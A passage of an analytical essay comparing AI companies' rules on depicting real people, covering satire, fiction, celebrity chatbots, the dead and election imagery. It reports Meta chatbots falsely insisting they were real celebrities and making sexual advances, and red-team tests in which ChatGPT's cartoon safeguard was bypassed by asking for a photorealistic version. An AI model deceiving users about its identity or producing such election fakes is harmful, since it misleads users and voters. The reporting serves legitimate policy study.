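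This approach requires a distinction between public and private people, which Joanne Jang wanted OpenAI to avoid. It is hard to set rules for satire without that distinction, because the best reason for allowing unwelcome ridicule is that people need to be able to criticise those with power or influence. Some targets fall in between, such as a waitress who becomes briefly famous for dropping a wedding cake. Jokes about the cake seem fair, but she hasn't given anyone a reason to joke about her weight.

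### The Altman clip

In early November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted an AI-generated video on Instagram to promote Muse, Meta's AI agent. It shows Wang and Mark Zuckerberg on a video call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jolly, Muse's furry mascot. Altman is dressed as Jolly, in a furry suit and face paint. The caption reads "When the homies meet about openai product strategy", presumably implying that OpenAI is copying Muse.

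The Verge broke the story, and summaries of its report disagree about whether the post was clearly disclosed as AI-generated. gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026) suggests that it wasn't, while Punto Informatico reports that the post carried an AI label, as Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton pointed out. The label matters less than usual in this case because few people will believe that Altman joined a rival's meeting dressed as its mascot.

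Meta's rule would not have required a label on a still image making the same joke. Wang had already posted one in September, an edited photograph in which the mascot held hands with both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He later deleted it, according to CINA Radio's *Meta AI Boss Posts Edited Altman-Dario Pic With PM Modi* (2026). This gap in the rule does little harm when a picture contains a cartoon mascot, but it matters more for pictures like the AI image of the actor Mia Goth that spread on Instagram in October without a label, over her representative's objections.

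Clayton also argued that Altman had made his face available for AI content. When OpenAI launched Sora, Altman let its users depict him. The app's most popular clip reportedly showed him stealing graphics cards (PC Gamer, *Apparently the most popular clip on OpenAI's new AI video app Sora*). Landymore, in *Sora 2 Is Generating Videos That Brutally Mock Sam Altman*, quotes his response to users' mockery: "Not sure what to make of this."

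But consent applies to a given use, and Meta's reasoning would extend it to any use by anyone. When Altman let Sora's users make fun of him, he did not agree to appear in a competitor's promotion. OpenAI had also closed Sora months before Wang posted his clip.

Satire is a better defence for Wang than consent. Altman is a public figure, the joke is about his company, and a furry suit is a mild humiliation. But the clip also promotes a product, Muse. Samsung relied on *Hustler v. Falwell* when Vanna White sued it over the robot in a blonde wig, and the appeals court rejected the comparison. The court reasoned that *Hustler* had parodied an advertisement to make fun of Falwell, whereas Samsung had run a real advertisement to sell video recorders. Because Wang's clip does make fun of Altman, it is easier to defend than the bakery's advertisement, which contains no commentary on the runner, but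 Meta would have been wise to ask Altman first.

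## Fiction, role-play and depictions of the dead

The best defence of Alexandr Wang's clip is that it makes fun of Sam Altman, but much fiction about real people makes no comment on them. In Alan Bennett's novella *The Uncommon Reader* (2007), Queen Elizabeth II follows her corgis to a mobile library behind the palace, borrows a book to be polite and becomes such a keen reader that her duties start to bore her. Bennett teases the Queen a little but doesn't attack her. She was alive at the time, and he didn't need her permission.

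*Fiction* is a story whose audience accepts that its events are invented. An audience may accept this about only some of the events. Viewers of the Netflix series *The Crown* knew the writers had made up the royal family's private conversations, but many probably believed the outline of the plot. In 2022, after the actor Judi Dench called for a disclaimer, Netflix described the series as a "fictional dramatisation" in the text beneath a trailer.

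### De Havilland v. FX Networks

The television series *Feud: Bette and Joan* (2017) dramatised the rivalry between the film stars Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. Catherine Zeta-Jones played their friend Olivia de Havilland, who was 100 when FX broadcast the series. FX had not asked de Havilland's permission. Her character appears for less than 17 of the 392 minutes. She gives an interview that never took place and calls her sister, Joan Fontaine, a "bitch", whereas the real de Havilland had called Fontaine a "dragon lady".

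De Havilland sued for violation of her right of publicity and for false light. The trial judge let the case go ahead, partly because FX had tried to portray her as realistically as possible and so had not turned her likeness into something new. In March 2018 a California appeals court dismissed the case. It said the judge's approach would expose film-makers to a publicity claim if a portrayal was accurate and to a false light claim if it was invented.

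The court held that a person portrayed in such a work "does not own history" and cannot veto the portrayal. It also found that the invented scenes would not be highly offensive to a reasonable viewer, and that writing fiction about someone is not the same as knowingly lying about them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

De Havilland therefore lost on consent, and her arguments about falsehood and injury also failed. But the series showed Zeta-Jones's face rather than hers, so the court did not have to decide how it would have ruled if FX had generated a young de Havilland from her old films.

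### Why a generated video might be different

Suppose a novelist invents a scene in which a living former prime minister burns letters in her garden the night before resigning. The novelist can publish the scene, and a studio can film it with an actor, without the former prime minister's permission. But a user who asks an AI for a video of the same scene, with her real face and voice, may get a refusal.

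Realism alone doesn't explain the difference between the film and the generated video, because both can be realistic. It matters more whether viewers can still tell that the work is fiction when someone posts a thirty-second clip. The actor's face stays in a clip from the film, so people who know what the prime minister looks like will see that an actor is playing her. The generated video may lose its only sign of being fiction when someone cuts off the title card. Viewers abroad, however, might not know the prime minister well enough to notice the actor.

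Ease of production is a weaker reason. A film takes a crew, months of work and usually a lawyer to read the script, while a generated video can take a few minutes and involve only the user. Companies should therefore expect many more careless or malicious videos. But a chatbot can write the garden scene as a short story just as quickly, and a company that allows the story can't refuse the video merely because it is easy to make. Ease of production does make the other reasons more pressing, because more videos multiply whatever harm each one does.

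That leaves the use of the person's actual face and voice, which film-makers did long before current AI models. For *Contact* (1997), Robert Zemeckis cut footage of President Bill Clinton talking about a rock from Mars into a story about a message from aliens. The White House complained but did not sue. The main problem was probably that Clinton had not agreed to be in the film, rather than deception, since few cinemagoers can have thought that aliens had really been in touch. Kirkpatrick's idea of conscription fits this well, because Zemeckis made Clinton appear to give a performance he never gave, whereas Zeta-Jones gave a performance of her own.

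Still, *Contact* did Clinton little harm, and it would be odd to treat it as a serious wrong. The prime minister has a reasonable claim to be asked because the garden video uses her real face, and the claim is stronger because the clip could easily pass for news. Together these reasons justify requiring her consent by default. They are much weaker if the scene is obviously impossible, such as one in which she burns the letters on the moon.

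A company could also offer a compromise between making the video and refusing. The model could invent an actor, give her the prime minister's haircut and a similar suit, and generate the scene with her. An amateur would then have roughly the freedom that FX had. The actor would have to look different enough from the prime minister for viewers to tell them apart, because a perfect double would bring back the original problem.

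### Written fiction under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

Written fiction avoids most of these difficulties, and the companies' rules for it are looser. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows extreme gore in appropriate contexts, including art. A thriller writer can therefore ask for a bloody murder, and that rule applies in the same way if the victim is a real senator. A cruel portrait of a living person falls under the default against gratuitous abuse, which users can explicitly override.

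OpenAI is stricter about true private facts. The model must not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online, with no exception for novels. It may rework such information only when the user has supplied it. ChatGPT could correct the grammar in a manuscript that mentions the diagnosis of the author's sister, but it shouldn't look up a neighbour's diagnosis to make a character more convincing.

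A novelist has more freedom to invent an affair for the prime minister than to print the prime minister's real phone number. Readers discount claims about an affair when they appear in a novel, but they can still use a real phone number they find there.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. He also noticed that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information when it explains the purpose of its highest-level rules. The Spec therefore probably still distinguishes between inventing things about people and disclosing private information about them.

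Anthropic exempts parody, satire and "clearly disclosed" fiction from its ban on impersonation. A user can ask Claude for a novella about a living monarch who discovers libraries, as long as nobody passes it off as a memoir. These exemptions don't extend to the separate ban on humiliating individuals. But Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors explicitly applies "in fictional settings or via roleplay", and the ban on humiliation has no such wording. This is some evidence that the humiliation ban is about how users treat actual people, not about unkind scenes in novels.

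### Chatbots that speak as real people

A chatbot that plays a real person generates its lines during the conversation, so some of them may contradict a label that calls it fiction. A publisher can avoid this problem when printing "a novel" on a book's cover, because the text inside won't change.

Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025), published in August, describes dozens of chatbots on Meta's platforms that used the names and likenesses of stars including Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them with Meta's chatbot-building tool. A product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. Meta said she had built her bots to test the product, but according to figures displayed by the bots, users had interacted with them more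 than 10 million times.

Over several weeks of testing, Reuters found that the bots often insisted they were the real stars. They routinely made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet them, with the Swift bot suggesting her Nashville home or her tour bus. When the tester asked bots of adult celebrities for intimate pictures, they produced photorealistic images of the celebrities in lingerie or in the bath. Users had also been able to create publicly available bots of child celebrities, including a 16-year-old actor.

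Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that celebrity characters were acceptable as long as the company had labelled them as parodies. He blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement and said that the tools should not have produced any pictures of child celebrities. Many, but not all, of the bots carried the label. Meta deleted about a dozen bots, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before the story appeared.

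The parody label didn't fit even the bots Meta applied it to. A Swift bot that asks a user whether he likes blonde girls is at best romantic fiction. It doesn't mock Swift or anything else, and calling it parody invokes a defence that exists to protect criticism. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the bots would qualify for the exception for entirely new work in California's publicity law, because they simply used the stars' images.

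The label was also unreliable as disclosure. A user who reads "parody" at the top of a chat and is then told by the bot that it really is Swift must decide which to believe, and lonely or confused people may believe the bot. Reuters had reported earlier that month on a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems who fell and died on his way to meet a different Meta chatbot. That bot was a variant of a persona Meta had developed with the influencer Kendall Jenner, and her cooperation with the original did nothing to protect him.

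Even a perfect label would have left Swift with a grievance. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA worried that users who form romantic attachments to such bots could endanger the stars, who already have trouble with stalkers. A label might not prevent this, since a stalker may know that he is talking to software. A bot that flirts in Swift's name on demand also comes close to what Rini and Cohen call virtual domination.

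Character.AI, a site where users build characters and chat with them, has relied on both disclosure and a ban on impersonation. In October 2024 Drew Crecente found a chatbot there using the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whom an ex-boyfriend had murdered in 2006. Character.AI removed the bot, citing its impersonation policy. The site also reminded users in their chats that characters were not real people, but that notice would not have comforted Crecente, who already knew the bot wasn't his daughter. The site hosted many characters based on celebrities and historical figures, so enforcement of the ban seems to have depended heavily on complaints.

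Anthropic's policy requires businesses that build chatbots on Claude to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. If they do, the policy seems to allow a chatbot that imitates a living novelist, although it prohibits erotic chats. Microsoft's code would require the novelist's explicit consent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles from December 2025 under which ChatGPT should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17, whoever the character is.

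Microsoft's rule protects the novelist better, but it would also stop a school from building a chatbot that explains a living scientist's ideas in her own voice. A more permissive rule could allow such bots if they disclose that they are software whenever a user asks, never propose to meet anyone, and avoid sexual content. The Swift bots would have met none of these conditions.

### Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora

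Sora's consent rule covered only living people, so users could still make videos of historical figures, and they quickly did. Some showed Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, and others showed him wrestling with Malcolm X. Viewers were unlikely to mistake these videos for archive footage.

Relatives of the dead objected anyway. Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the comedian Robin Williams. King's daughter Bernice agreed and asked people to stop making videos of her own father.

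On 16 October 2025 OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate said in a joint statement that OpenAI had paused videos of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting such people, but said public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likenesses. Representatives of other dead people could also ask OpenAI to block depictions of them.

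OpenAI thus let estates opt out on behalf of the dead. As usual with opt-out rules, the weakness is that somebody has to notice the videos and complain. King's estate is well organised and has long defended its rights, but a civil rights worker who died in the same decade with no children would have had nobody to write to OpenAI.

Estates can also block depictions that aren't insulting. When Ava DuVernay made the film *Selma* (2014), the King estate had already licensed the film rights to King's speeches elsewhere, so she wrote new speeches in his style for the actor David Oyelowo. She could do that because the estate owned the words but not the right to portray him. A complete block on King's likeness in a video app leaves no such workaround. It stops videos of King making monkey noises, but it also stops a history teacher from showing her class the view from the Lincoln Memorial as King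 began to speak.

### Whose interest protection serves

Some people give or refuse consent in advance by leaving instructions for how their image may be used after they die. Robin Williams restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death in 2014. A company that respects consent has a good reason to respect that choice until 2039, whatever his children think of videos of him.

Most people leave no instructions, and then it is less clear whom a company would be protecting.

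| Interest | Who could give permission | How long protection should last |
|---|---|---|
| The dead person's own | The person, before death | No natural end, though their wishes become harder to guess |
| The family's grief | Close relatives | Until the people who knew them have died |
| The heirs' income | Whoever owns the rights | Any term that lawmakers choose |
| The public's knowledge of history | Nobody, but a clear label may be enough | As long as a fake could fool people |

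The dead person's own interest is the most disputed. Epicurus thought that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist when it comes, and by the same reasoning an insulting video can't harm King. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that some interests, such as having a good name, can outlast us, and that defeating them harms the person who once had them. If Feinberg is right, a bachelor with no close family has as strong a claim as a man with four children. Awkwardly, Julius Caesar would then have an equally strong claim. A company could answer that most people care less about what happens centuries after their death, but this would be a guess, since it can't ask the people concerned.

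Grief explains the reactions to Sora better. Zelda Williams complained about videos people were sending her, and Drew Crecente's distress had nothing to do with whether his daughter could be harmed. Protection based on grief would last for a generation or two, which seems about right for King and clearly excludes Caesar. It would also give relatives authority the dead person might not have wanted them to have.

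In May 2025, an Arizona court was shown an AI video of Christopher Pelkey at the sentencing of the man who had shot him dead in a road-rage incident. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had made the video and written its script, in which he forgave his killer. The video was labeled as AI-generated. Wales knew her brother well and may have guessed correctly, but her consent could not show that he would have forgiven anyone. The judge praised the video, which was used in a setting where words attributed to Pelkey carried unusual weight.

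The law mostly protects income. California's right of publicity lasts for 70 years after death, which is longer than many of the mourners will live. Since 2025 a California statute has also covered digital replicas of the dead in films and recordings, with an exception for historical and biographical works, including partly fictional ones. As in Tennessee's law, the exception doesn't cover a deliberate fake that passes for an authentic recording. This is a sensible limit for fiction because it allows a film about King but not a forged newsreel.

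Google has the clearest rule on the dead of any of the AI companies. Its ban on deceptive impersonation without disclosure covers people "living or dead" and has no time limit, which suits the public's interest in history. The ban would prohibit a forged recording of King endorsing a modern candidate, but not the depictions of him making monkey noises, because those deceived nobody.

OpenAI's likeness clause doesn't mention the dead, and its consent requirement produces odd results for them. If only the person depicted can consent, then someone who left no instructions never can, and whether a depiction of them breaks the rule depends only on whether it could confuse people. If an estate can consent instead, the family could approve a misleading video that the dead person would have hated. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's ban on impersonating "real individuals" includes the dead, but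 the clause is about misleading an audience, and a forged letter from King would mislead readers as much as one from a living senator.

SpaceXSI's reliance on publicity rights gives the least predictable results, because those rights can depend on where a person lived when they died. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that Marilyn Monroe had no publicity rights after death, because her executors, trying to save tax in the 1960s, had told the authorities that she was a resident of New York, not California. That ruling could partly determine whether a Grok user may put her face in a labelled advertisement.

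## Political imagery

A serving senator's objection to a picture about her politics should count for less than almost anyone else's. Her votes bind people who never chose her, and they need to be able to examine and mock her without her permission. She should still be protected from sexual fakes, because holding office gives nobody a reason to make them.

Politics also makes deception more serious. Someone who wrongly believes an actor was rude to a waiter may skip her next film, but a voter who wrongly believes police have arrested a candidate may help elect her opponent, who then governs everyone, including people who spotted the fake. Newspapers can correct the story the next morning, but officials almost never rerun an election because some voters believed a fake picture.

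Politicians often mislead voters with words, and few people want an AI company to decide which political claims are true. With pictures, a company can mostly avoid deciding this by asking only whether the picture looks like a recording. A generated photograph of a candidate's arrest isn't a record of it, even if police did arrest the candidate that morning, so a model can decline to make one without checking the news. Text is harder to judge because an invented quotation from a senator looks exactly like a real one.

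### Rules about elections

Anthropic bars content made to "falsely appear to come from" a real candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet. Its examples include fabricated endorsements and "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic". Disclosing that the media is synthetic therefore avoids this violation. The candidate's permission matters only indirectly, because a letter she authorised does come from her.

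Read closely, this clause doesn't cover the fake photograph of the candidate's arrest, because the photograph is about her but isn't presented as coming from her. The clause would apply if someone passed the picture off as a news agency's. Another clause covers the photograph by barring "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", including information about candidates.

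Anthropic's October 2026 revision, which took effect in November, moved the ban on posing as a human. ConductAtlas also records an older heading for the election rules, "Do Not Compromise Elections or Democratic Processes". The current heading, "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes", no longer mentions elections, which suits clauses that apply to officials and news outlets year-round.

Anthropic has no general ban on campaigning. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes testing Claude on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, with "creating campaign content" counted as legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Anthropic wrote the test to fit its own policy, and both models are now out of date, but the test shows what the company wants Claude to help with.

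OpenAI's usage policies bar "political campaigning" without qualification, but a help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines the term much more narrowly, as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate may use ChatGPT to help draft a speech that she will deliver herself, but not to write a different letter for each group of voters, even if an aide reads every letter before it goes out. The rule applies to everyone, including people with no connection to a campaign.

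OpenAI's stated reason for this ban is to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". That is a reason for caution about mass persuasion, whoever appears in the pictures, and it doesn't depend on deception, consent or dignity. A campaign would break the ban by having ChatGPT adapt an accurate leaflet for 5,000 voters. OpenAI lists fake endorsements and "deceptive synthetic media" separately among the uses it prohibits.

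It is less clear what "scaled" means for a picture. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. This suggests that the number of versions matters more than the number of viewers, so one image in a television advertisement might not count as scaled even if it reached two million people.

Midjourney has a broader ban, on images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election", so even an honest campaign poster breaks it. Midjourney also forbids "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", which on a literal reading rules out a good deal of political cartooning. When the company blocked images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2024, its chief executive, David Holz, explained that he didn't want to spend all his time "trying to police political speech",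 according to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*. A total ban saves a small company from having to judge which political pictures are fair, but it also blocks the fair ones.

Google's policy on generative AI bars misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" that are meant to deceive, but it does not ban campaigning. Google also lets candidates and journalists request the removal of AI imagery of themselves from YouTube, according to its *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. If YouTube granted every request, candidates could remove satire as well as hoaxes. The tool makes more sense as a source of evidence, since a candidate is well placed to know whether she gave the speech in a video.

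SpaceXSI has no clause about elections. The fake arrest would still break its rule against portraying someone in a false light, and a separate ban on fabricating "documents", "endorsements" and "evidence" could cover much election disinformation. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a model that others can download and run, starts by banning violations of the law or other people's rights, but that clause prohibits a political fake only where some law already does.

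### A candidate who fakes his own crowd

A candidate for governor draws 300 people to a town square. That evening he asks an image model for a photograph of himself addressing 10,000 people there, which he plans to post without a label. He has consented to the picture, and it flatters him. Everyone in the crowd is invented, so the picture uses nobody else's likeness.

Deception is the only reason for a company to refuse to make a fake photograph of a candidate's rally, as with the flattering photograph of a candidate in a flooded town. Voters treat a photograph of a rally as evidence of support. Some may abandon a third candidate because they think the one pictured is the only challenger with a chance, and donors may send him money for the same reason. The harm is probably smaller than that of a fake arrest, and there is no obvious victim to complain. His opponent might, but she isn't in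 the picture, so a rule about likenesses gives her no standing.

OpenAI's likeness clause doesn't apply because the candidate consented, leaving only its general ban on deceit. Anthropic's ban on misleading political information covers the picture, but its clause about content that falsely appears to come from a candidate doesn't, because the picture does come from him. Microsoft's code for business customers addresses the case most directly, since it bars simulating politicians even with their consent.

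| Company | Accurate leaflet with a drawing of the candidate, adapted for thousands of voters | Unlabelled fake photograph of a candidate's arrest | Candidate's own fake crowd, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbidden as scaled campaigning | Forbidden | Forbidden as deceit |
| Anthropic | Allowed, unless it conceals that AI made it | Forbidden as misleading information | Forbidden as misleading information |
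| Google | Allowed | Forbidden if the user means to deceive | Forbidden if the user means to deceive |
| SpaceXSI | Allowed | Forbidden as false light | Probably forbidden as fabricated evidence |
| Midjourney | Forbidden as campaigning | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A ban on all realistic fakes of consenting politicians would go too far. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes an advertisement from Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York, in which an AI-generated Cuomo trades on the stock exchange, drives a subway train and washes skyscraper windows. The images had a glossy look that regular internet users would recognise as AI, and hardly anyone can have believed that Cuomo really did these jobs.

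Anika Collier Navaroli, a journalism professor at Columbia, told CJR that such advertisements normalise a technique that will be "really bad when used in malicious ways". She may be right about the trend, but Cuomo's advertisement did little damage itself, and a company that refused it would be punishing him for what other campaigns might do. But voters would probably believe the crowd picture and could easily act on it. A model could instead offer the candidate a picture of a packed square that is clearly an illustration.

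### OpenAI's election cartoons

OpenAI now does something similar for certain election scenes. In a 20 October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), it announced that it produces cartoons when users request images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. A user who asks for a photograph of armed men outside a polling station should get a cartoon of them.

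OpenAI argues that a cartoon reduces the risk that someone will mistake an imagined scene for "documentary evidence", while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. Josh Lawson, its head of elections, told CNET that the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" and add friction for bad actors. This reasoning is purely about deception, since the measure does not change the subject of the picture and removes only the features that make it look like a recording.

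Drawing the image in a cartoon style has advantages over both refusing to make it and labeling it. A refusal would stop even a magazine that wants to illustrate an article about voter intimidation, and people can't crop out a cartoon style as they can a label.

Even an obvious cartoon can spread an accusation. Suppose a user asks for a cartoon of a named county clerk feeding ballots into a shredder. Nobody will mistake it for a photograph, but some people may think it shows something that happened, as a courtroom sketch does. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, says in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation. The cartoon style would do little to protect a clerk who received such threats.

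Drawing her as a cartoon doesn't make the image any less humiliating either. To protect her, a company has to refuse the request as defamation or harassment, whatever the style. OpenAI says its bans on election interference and on discouraging people from voting still apply to cartoons, but neither ban is about the person in the picture.

The measure is also narrow. OpenAI applies it to scenes of interference and to images that may discourage voting, and doesn't mention candidates. A request for a fake photograph of a candidate being arrested for falsifying her expenses might therefore produce a photorealistic image, unless another safeguard prevents it.

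A week after the announcement, Mike Pearl of Gizmodo found a simpler weakness, which he describes in *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (Pearl, 2026). He asked ChatGPT for a security-camera image of someone secretly emptying a backpack of ballots into a bin outside a church in Duluth, Minnesota, with voters coming and going in the background. ChatGPT drew a cartoon, then made it photorealistic when he asked. The result looked a little staged, but he found it plausible enough that he added a watermark before publishing it.

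CNET had tried something similar with immigration agents at a polling place. ChatGPT also drew a cartoon in that test, but it refused the follow-up request. Each outlet reported a single attempt with a different scene, so the tests don't show how often the protection fails. But Pearl succeeded on his first try with about the most obvious follow-up. Google's Gemini refused his original prompt, replying that it couldn't generate "unsafe images". That refusal protects better against fraud, but it would also have blocked a satirist who used the same prompt.

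### What testers could get the models to make

The Brennan Center ran a broader study between February and August 2026, which Ahmed (2026) describes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. He and his colleagues first put false claims about elections to six chatbots, drawing on the social media feeds of people who deny election results. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure. The researchers then asked AI tools for deceptive pictures, video and audio. Every tool they tested produced something false and convincing, which they counted as a failure.

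The fakes included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. None of these has to show an identifiable person, so a company could perfectly enforce every rule about likeness, consent and dignity and still produce all of them. Rules about real people can therefore be only a small part of a defence against election disinformation, and the rest has to address deception.

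*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the researchers reran their image prompts in October, only one of the companies behind the six image generators, OpenAI, showed real improvement. ChatGPT, which had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, now consistently drew cartoons. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

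Pearl's experience is consistent with these results. He got past the cartoon with a second request, which the Brennan Center's prompts may not have included, and Gemini can refuse one prompt and accept another. But his test shows that a model's response can change after a follow-up request.

The researchers also found that safeguards varied within a single product. In the spring, the slower version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake Homeland Security memo without a watermark labeling it as fictional, while the faster version agreed to remove the watermark when asked. By October, the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused altogether.

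Some tools complied with most of a request but quietly dropped the damaging detail. When the researchers asked for someone tampering with mail ballots, an image generator made by the company Runway produced the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers uploaded the picture and asked it to. Ahmed suggests that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a substitution anyone can reverse. This is a fair criticism of any safeguard that produces a nearly finished fake, which arguably includes a cartoon with the right composition.

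Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise AI-generated pictures, including ones they had made themselves. They still failed when the researchers retested them after a California law began requiring companies to provide information about the origin of AI images and free tools for detecting them. Hidden marks can still be useful, since OpenAI designed its watermark to survive screenshots and has previewed a separate website that checks for it. But voters may well ask the chatbot they already use, and a confident wrong answer could make a fake more believable.

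NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested OpenAI's new image generator on pictures of real politicians. *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (NewsGuard, 2026), published on 28 October, found that the generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The testers were trying to get such images, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of ordinary pictures of candidates are false.

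OpenAI's own figures for Images 2.5 look very different, with about 90% of prompts for forbidden political images ending in an acceptable picture. The two organisations used different prompts and probably disagree about what is acceptable. For example, a tester might ask for a candidate taking a cheque from an arms dealer she has never met, and the model might draw her shaking hands with him instead. OpenAI's grader might accept the tamer picture, while someone checking for false claims might count it as a failure because it still shows a meeting that never happened.

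NewsGuard's result is also consistent with the Brennan Center's praise for OpenAI, because the cartoon measure was not designed for candidates. A company that protects the voting process well may still do little to stop fake pictures of candidates.

*Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026), a test NewsGuard published on 4 December, found that ChatGPT's new image generator readily produced fake front pages of real newspapers carrying false claims about European leaders. The test again counted a picture as a failure if it passed on a false claim, but much of a fake front page's credibility comes from the newspaper's name. A rule about a prime minister's likeness wouldn't apply to a front page that accused her of taking bribes without showing her face. Anthropic's clause explicitly includes content that falsely appears to come from a news outlet,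 while OpenAI has to rely on its general bans on deceit and impersonation.

These tests all used harmful requests, so they don't show much about what companies let people do with images of politicians in general. In October 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested this by asking six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all fifteen, and Meta's tools blocked only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. Sora depicted nobody who hadn't opted in. The Columbia Journalism Review treats these results as a measure of permissiveness, which is sensible because attending a protest is not disreputable, though a fake image of it could still mislead people about a politician's loyalties. All of these companies have changed their models since, so the ranking may no longer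 hold.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

By mid-October 2026, political groups had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated advertisements for the US midterm elections, according to Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*. Most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Examples in Solender (2026), *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, include defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

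The final total was higher, at $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (Nieman Lab, November 2026). The article cites a count by Poynter, a journalism institute, in which about 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The total was over 3,000 times the figure for 2024, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 that year. That is so low that the earlier count may have missed a good deal, though the growth would still be enormous after any plausible correction.

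Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 advertisements that used AI-generated material, and that most didn't disclose it. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026) puts the undisclosed share at more than 70%.

That doesn't mean 70% were deceptive. The project counted videos made even partly with AI, and some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage. An unlabelled AI wheat field behind a candidate's slogan doesn't mislead anyone about anything important. A better measure would be the share of realistic fakes of real people that carried no label.

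At the other extreme, Fortune describes a deepfake in which a Texas Senate candidate delivers a fabricated monologue. A consent rule would forbid it even with a label, while a disclosure rule like Anthropic's would allow it if the label were clear. Disclosure is normally the better test for politicians, since opponents have always attributed invented words to each other. But a realistic speech to camera looks like a confession, and in the experiments on warnings, fake confessions kept much of their effect on viewers who knew they were fake. A company would therefore have good reason to refuse a realistic monologue containing a damaging admission, and to offer an actor or a caricature reading the same script instead.

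OpenAI's and Midjourney's bans on campaigning didn't keep AI out of the election. Campaigns had other tools, since neither Google nor SpaceXSI has such a ban, and anyone can run a downloaded model without a company watching. A ban by one company mostly determines which product a campaign uses. It can still make sense for a company that doesn't want to take part in campaigning, but it is unlikely to protect voters by itself.

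OpenAI also supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill in Congress that would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Placing the duty on distributors is sensible because they usually have more information about a fake's purpose than was available to the model that made it. Courts might still object to the bill, as one did to California's election deepfake law in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

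Some fakes came from outside the campaigns. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes it as linked to Russia and probably AI-generated. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its falsehoods. Someone could therefore learn of the accusation from a chatbot without ever seeing the odd lip movements or lack of a source that might have made a viewer suspicious.

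Much less is known about whether any of this changed votes. Money spent on an advertisement doesn't show that it persuaded anyone, and deepfakes didn't play a large part in the 2024 election, despite widespread fears beforehand. Comparing results in 2026 won't easily settle the question, because one party's allies ran about nine in ten of the AI advertisements. Any effect of the fakes is therefore hard to separate from everything else that party's campaigns did in the same races. The experiments measured damage to the reputations of fictional politicians, but participants didn't have to decide whether to vote against a real politician.

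## Inconsistencies in the policies and the rules that might remove them

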